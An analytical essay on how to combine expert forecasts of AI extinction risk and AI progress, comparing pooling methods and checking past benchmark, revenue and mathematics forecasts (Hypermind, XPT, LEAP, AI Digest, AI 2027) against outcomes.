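Cooke notes that some researchers argue against combining experts' distributions at all unless a policy decision requires it. That argument is strong for AI risk, because a pooled figure of 10% or 1.7% is far from what either group believes, yet looks like a consensus. It also hides where the groups agree. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or a severe drop in human well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the gap between their estimates for this century, 20% and 0.12%, is therefore a disagreement about timing.

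The argument for publishing a single estimate is that somebody has to make a decision. A government that sets a safety budget acts as if the risk had some value, even if it never states that value. If analysts publish only a range, each reader can pick the end that suits them. Of the seven publications that reported a date from the AI Impacts survey, six gave only the earlier of its two dates.

Working backwards from the decision shows whether a pooled number is necessary. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.1%, both groups' estimates exceed it, so both should support the precaution. One participant on the sceptical side similarly said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. If the threshold is 30%, both groups should oppose the precaution. If it is 1%, the groups disagree, but both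 ways of averaging their estimates support the precaution. The decision depends on the pooling rule only if the threshold is between 1.7% and 10%.

An analyst should therefore publish each group's estimate and the spread within the group, and say who was in it and how the question was worded. If a decision requires a single number, the linear pool is easier to defend, because each weight is the probability the analyst assigns to that group being right, which others can dispute. An official who gives the concerned group a weight of one in ten gets a risk of 2.1%, and one who gives it one in a hundred gets 0.3%.

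## How past combined forecasts about AI compared with outcomes

By late 2026, many questions about AI progress had known answers, so analysts could check the combined forecasts. If forecast intervals are too narrow, outcomes fall outside them on both sides, and widening them is the right fix. If the intervals are centred in the wrong place, the misses fall mostly on one side. If one unexpected development pushes many outcomes past their intervals together, those misses provide little more evidence than a single miss would about how often the method fails.

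Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most errors were underestimates. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, and only slightly.

The timing of that review exaggerates the pattern of forecasts being too low. Todd wrote in October 2026, and many of the forecasts had deadlines at the end of 2026 or later. A forecast is known to be too low as soon as a record score passes it, but nobody can know it was too high until the deadline. Questions that have already closed don't have this problem, and the forecasts for several of them were also too low.

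### Benchmark contests from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters worked on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. They gave full probability distributions, which Hypermind combined into one. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

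| Benchmark | Combined forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the upper tails of the combined distributions. The forecasters expected the best MATH score, which was 6.9% when the contest began, to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They had also predicted a score just above 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, but models reached that score three years early.

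Part of the problem was that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the outcome. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the outcome would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no limit on its width. The score that models reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. A wider interval might have contained the MMLU outcome, but the MATH forecast was centred too low.

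The MATH outcome also depended on luck, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7% and the same forecast would have been too high. When scores advance in jumps, the outcome on a given date depends partly on luck, and a forecast needs a long upper tail even if its centre is right.

The next round went better for forecasters who had taken the surprise into account. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast distributions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH outcome, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU outcome at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but missed badly on MMLU again, despite having an extra month of information.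 Steinhardt had warned that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already have given about 74%.

Two questions are too few to show that Steinhardt or Metaculus was well calibrated. The MATH outcome also depended on the contest rules, which excluded the training data behind a technique that would have raised the score by about 10 points. But the second round shows that forecasters can correct the centre of their forecasts within a year if they learn from the first miss.

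### Four questions from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose estimates of extinction risk differed so much between groups, also asked about near-term AI progress. By mid-2025 four of those questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
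|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the probability of a result at least that good, it also shows which intervals would have contained the outcome. A central 90% interval leaves 5% of the probability above its upper end, so the experts' 90% intervals would have contained all four outcomes, and the superforecasters' would have contained all except the olympiad gold. A central 50% interval leaves 25% above its upper end, so the superforecasters' 50% intervals would have missed all four outcomes. The experts' would have missed the MATH and olympiad outcomes, and the MMLU outcome would have been at the upper end of their interval.

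The wider intervals were reasonably accurate, but the centres were less so, since all eight probabilities are below 50%. If the centres had been right, about half the outcomes would have fallen below them.

Some of the superforecasters' early answers were out of date. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although the record had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt suggests that some of them may not have had time to consider the new result. After they revised their forecasts, Metaculus still gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed their new 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The final probabilities of 9.3% for MATH and 7.2% for MMLU suggest that both scores ended up just below the revised 95th percentiles.

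Domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI questions, but those questions are a small part of the record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved.

### The expert panel that began in 2025

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. For most numerical questions, each person gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The headline forecast is the median of the experts'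 50th percentiles. The researchers also fit a curve to each expert's three answers and combine the curves in a linear pool, which they call a pooled distribution.

| Question | Date of survey | Median expert | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 31% | 41% (final) |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
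| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. When eight teams of strong students and subject experts tried 23 of them, the average team solved 19%, the same share as the best AI model the forecasters knew about. Forecasters with low estimates often argued that the fastest progress was over, or that good training data was scarce. The median forecast of 31% still looked right in mid-October, when the best single run had scored 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). Most of the forecast's error arose in the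 last ten weeks of the year.

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. However, a commenter pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the leading models before it had each solved one. If the problems are independent, a score of 33% has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 exceeded it by about three. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

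The noise in such a small test also pushes the outcome upward. The question is resolved by the best score, so one lucky run can raise the answer permanently, and later unlucky runs can't offset it. Forecasters should therefore predict a higher score than they expect from a typical run of the best model.

Todd counts the time-horizon forecast as beaten too, because most forecasters expected about three hours. The figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* exceeded only the public's median of 3 hours, and was below the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. But more than seven months of the year remained. At METR's original doubling time of 207 days, a record of 3.1 hours in May would become about 6.9 hours by the end of December.

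Todd also took part in the panel. He forecast an 80% horizon of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, which seemed on track in October. He counts three of his formal forecasts as within his interval and two as misses, both far too low.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The most striking miss was in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one since they were announced in 2000. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved another in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, but that formal validation could take several years.

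If the solution holds, it came about 28 years before the median date, but that gap is misleading because a median of 2054 still allows for some chance of a solution by 2026. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. The outcome would still be a bad surprise, but one that a calibrated forecaster should expect once in 25 such questions. We can't tell how much probability the respondents put on an early date without the percentiles each of them gave.

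Later forecasts were closer to the outcome. In August and September 2025, the median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving at most 30% and another quarter at least 81%. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027.

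Some of the low estimates reflected the prize's rules rather than doubts about AI. At least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the prize, and several forecasters thought this made the earlier dates almost impossible. An analyst who treated their answers as estimates of AI's mathematical ability would have underestimated it.

### Three intervals for the same question

The intervals for the average forecast, a typical expert's own forecast and the linear pool differ greatly in width. The FrontierMath questions allow a direct comparison because Murphy and colleagues report both how much the experts disagreed and how uncertain they were individually.

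The interval for the average forecast depends on the spread of the experts' central estimates. For the end of 2025, the middle half of those estimates ran from 27.3% to 37.5%. If their distribution was roughly normal, their standard deviation was 10.2 / 1.349, or 7.6 percentage points. With 339 experts, the standard error of the average would be 7.6 / √339, or 0.41 points.

The typical expert's own middle half ran from 23.3% to 41.3%. The linear pool includes both kinds of spread, so its variance is the sum of the two. For curves that are roughly normal, the widths combine in the same way as standard deviations:

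width of the pool's middle half ≈ √(18.0² + 10.2²) = 20.7 points

This shortcut can be checked against pooled distributions that the panel published for other questions. It comes within 3% of the published widths for trips in driverless taxis, and is 14% too wide for sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The results for FrontierMath are:

| Interval | Score at end of 2025 | Score at end of 2027 |
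|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the average forecast | 30.2% to 31.8% | 53% to 57% |
| Typical expert's own middle half | 23.3% to 41.3% | 38% to 70% |
| Linear pool's middle half | 20.7% to 41.3% | 34% to 76% |
| Outcome | 40.7% | At least 94% |

For 2025, the 95% interval for the average missed the outcome and would have had to be 12 times as wide to reach it. The other two intervals barely contained the outcome, but they are only 50% intervals.

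For 2027, all three ranges had missed more than a year before the deadline. To include the outcome, the interval for the average would need to be 17 times as wide, the typical expert's range 2.6 times and the linear pool's 1.8 times. A 50% interval should miss half the time, so the size of the miss matters more than the miss itself. When fitted to the typical expert's answers, a beta curve, one of the shapes the panel uses for its pooled distributions, gives only about a 1% chance of a score of 94% or more. Even for 2030, the typical expert's 75th percentile was 93%.

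The linear pool was the best of the three, but it can't widen a forecast much. Across all LEAP questions that asked for percentiles, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the pool's variance, and disagreement among them accounted for 51%. The pool's standard deviation is therefore about 1/√0.49, or 1.4, times that of a typical expert. This extra width helps against ordinary overconfidence, but the forecast for the 2027 question needed much more.

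The other records permit only part of this test:

| Record | Interval for the average | Typical forecaster's interval | Combined distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2022 | No data | Lifland's missed on MATH | Missed on MATH and MMLU |
| XPT, four AI questions | No data | No data | 90% intervals: 7 of 8 would have contained the outcome |
| LEAP, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizon | No data | No data | No data |
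| AI Impacts, 2024 | No data | No data | No data |

The XPT entry treats each group's probabilities as a combined distribution. The missing data are a serious limit because FrontierMath is the only benchmark on which all three intervals can be compared. For the questions with no data, the medians show only that the central forecasts were too low or are likely to prove too low, not whether the forecasters had allowed for that possibility.

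### Why widening both sides helps so little

When a centre is too low, an interval that grows equally in both directions spends half of its extra width on the wrong side. Suppose a forecaster's errors have standard deviation s and the outcomes are on average b above the centre. An interval that extends w on either side has coverage

Φ((w − b)/s) − Φ((−w − b)/s)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The next table gives the half-width needed for 95% coverage, in units of s:

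| Bias (b/s) | Half-width needed | Width compared with an unbiased forecast | Outcomes below the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 1.0 times | 50% |
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.4 times | 16% |
| 2 | 3.64 | 1.9 times | 2% |
| 3 | 4.64 | 2.4 times | 0.1% |

If forecasts are too low by two standard deviations, an analyst can restore 95% coverage by nearly doubling the interval's width. But only 2% of outcomes then fall in the lower half, so someone who plans for the middle of the range will still usually plan for too low a value.

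The lower half of a symmetric interval can include outcomes that are already impossible. For FrontierMath in 2027, an interval centred on 55% that reaches 94% starts at 16%, but the best model had already scored 19% when the experts answered, and a record can't fall. For MATH in 2022, an interval centred on 12.7% that reached 50.3% would start at minus 25%. Making the interval symmetric in log-odds avoids negative scores, but it would still start at 2%, well below the existing record of 6.9%.

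The Birge ratio and the random-effects model both widen an interval symmetrically on the scale the analyst chooses. The random-effects model can also move the centre by changing the weights, but only within the range of the sources' estimates.

Moving the centre of a combined forecast requires evidence from outside the set of forecasts, such as a record of past misses or a faster trend. Todd found two mistakes in his early forecasts. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between it and the slower one. A linear pool of the two would have kept more probability on the faster trend. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to these scores, a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double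 the odds of a correct answer. Someone who expects equal steps in percentage points would predict a rise from 10% to only 12%. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

A general rule to expect faster progress would have made some technology forecasts worse. In the XPT, forecasters were much too optimistic about two climate technologies:

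| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The carbon-capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60, so the forecasters weren't simply pessimistic about technology. A correction learned from AI questions would have made these forecasts less accurate.

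The XPT also supports combining forecasts. The median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual performance. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but didn't beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple rules. A median reduces the errors that forecasters make independently, so it can be more accurate than individual forecasts but still be centred on the wrong value if forecasters share a mistaken belief about the pace of AI.

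One group of forecasters had roughly the right centre for AI as well. In an online survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Quantity at end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
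| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Some forecasts were too high and others too low, as expected when the central estimate is about right. For FrontierMath, the AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right, while LEAP's experts were about 10 points too low, even though their forecast covered a period several months shorter. The groups' beliefs and information may explain the difference, but the method of combining forecasts doesn't, because both results are medians. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents had also seen a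 reported FrontierMath score of 24% for OpenAI's o3 model, whereas LEAP gave its experts a baseline of 19% from Epoch AI's own tests.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. Even the group that expected them by 2030 underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would at most triple, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

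*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project and others, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence soon after. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. At those rates, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 16 to 18 months.

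The grade depends on the method used to combine the predictions. Grouping them by category first gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The errors also varied by subject. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, well above the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest AI company.

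*AI 2027* described a course of events presented as the most likely one, and was not meant as a combined forecast or a median. It gave no intervals around its numbers, so the grading can't test coverage. The grading does show that actual progress was slower than the fastest published scenario but faster than the medians of most panels. Similarly, Todd estimates that what company leaders said would happen within six months usually took between six and 18. Including such views in a linear pool with modest weight would have given an analyst a longer upper tail without having to accept their dates.

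Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026.

### One acceleration and many misses

The many misses on AI are not independent tests of the forecasters. Scores on MATH, FrontierMath and the mathematical olympiad all rise when models get better at mathematical reasoning. Developers use similar training methods for programming, which affects LiveCodeBench Pro scores and time horizons. If the errors on eight such questions had a correlation of 0.7, the eight questions would provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

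The probability of the four XPT outcomes occurring together depends heavily on whether they were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four results would be at least this good, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. If a single advance could produce all four, the chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

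Multiplying the probabilities also exaggerates the failure, because four results that were each slightly better than expected would have a small product too. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such probabilities, corrects for this. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about 0.8% of the time and as badly as the experts about 13% of the time. The experts' record on these questions is therefore consistent with good calibration, even without assuming a common cause. The superforecasters' record is hard to explain by chance if the questions were independent, but much easier if one advance drove all four results.

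The jump on MATH in June 2022 came before the acceleration of 2024, so the whole record contains at least two separate surprises. Progress was faster than forecast both times, which is some reason to give faster progress more weight, but two events can't show how large the correction should be. An analyst who treated a dozen missed forecasts as independent could become very confident in a large upward correction just as progress slowed or a benchmark neared its maximum score.

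*The knowability of the future*, the largest study of combined forecasts, covers about one million resolved contracts on four prediction markets. The contracts spanned twelve subject areas and ran from hours to years. Their prices can be read as probabilities, and these were well calibrated overall, meaning that events happened about as often as the prices implied. This held despite some systematic biases, even early on, when traders had little information.

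This is strong evidence that combining many people's judgements can work, and it counts against a general rule that pooled forecasts are overconfident. But an average over a million contracts can hide a failure in one small area. Suppose 100,000 contracts are priced at 10%, and 2,000 of them concern AI progress. If half the AI events happen and the other contracts are priced exactly right, 10.8% of all events happen. The market would look well calibrated at that price, even though its probabilities for AI were five times too low.
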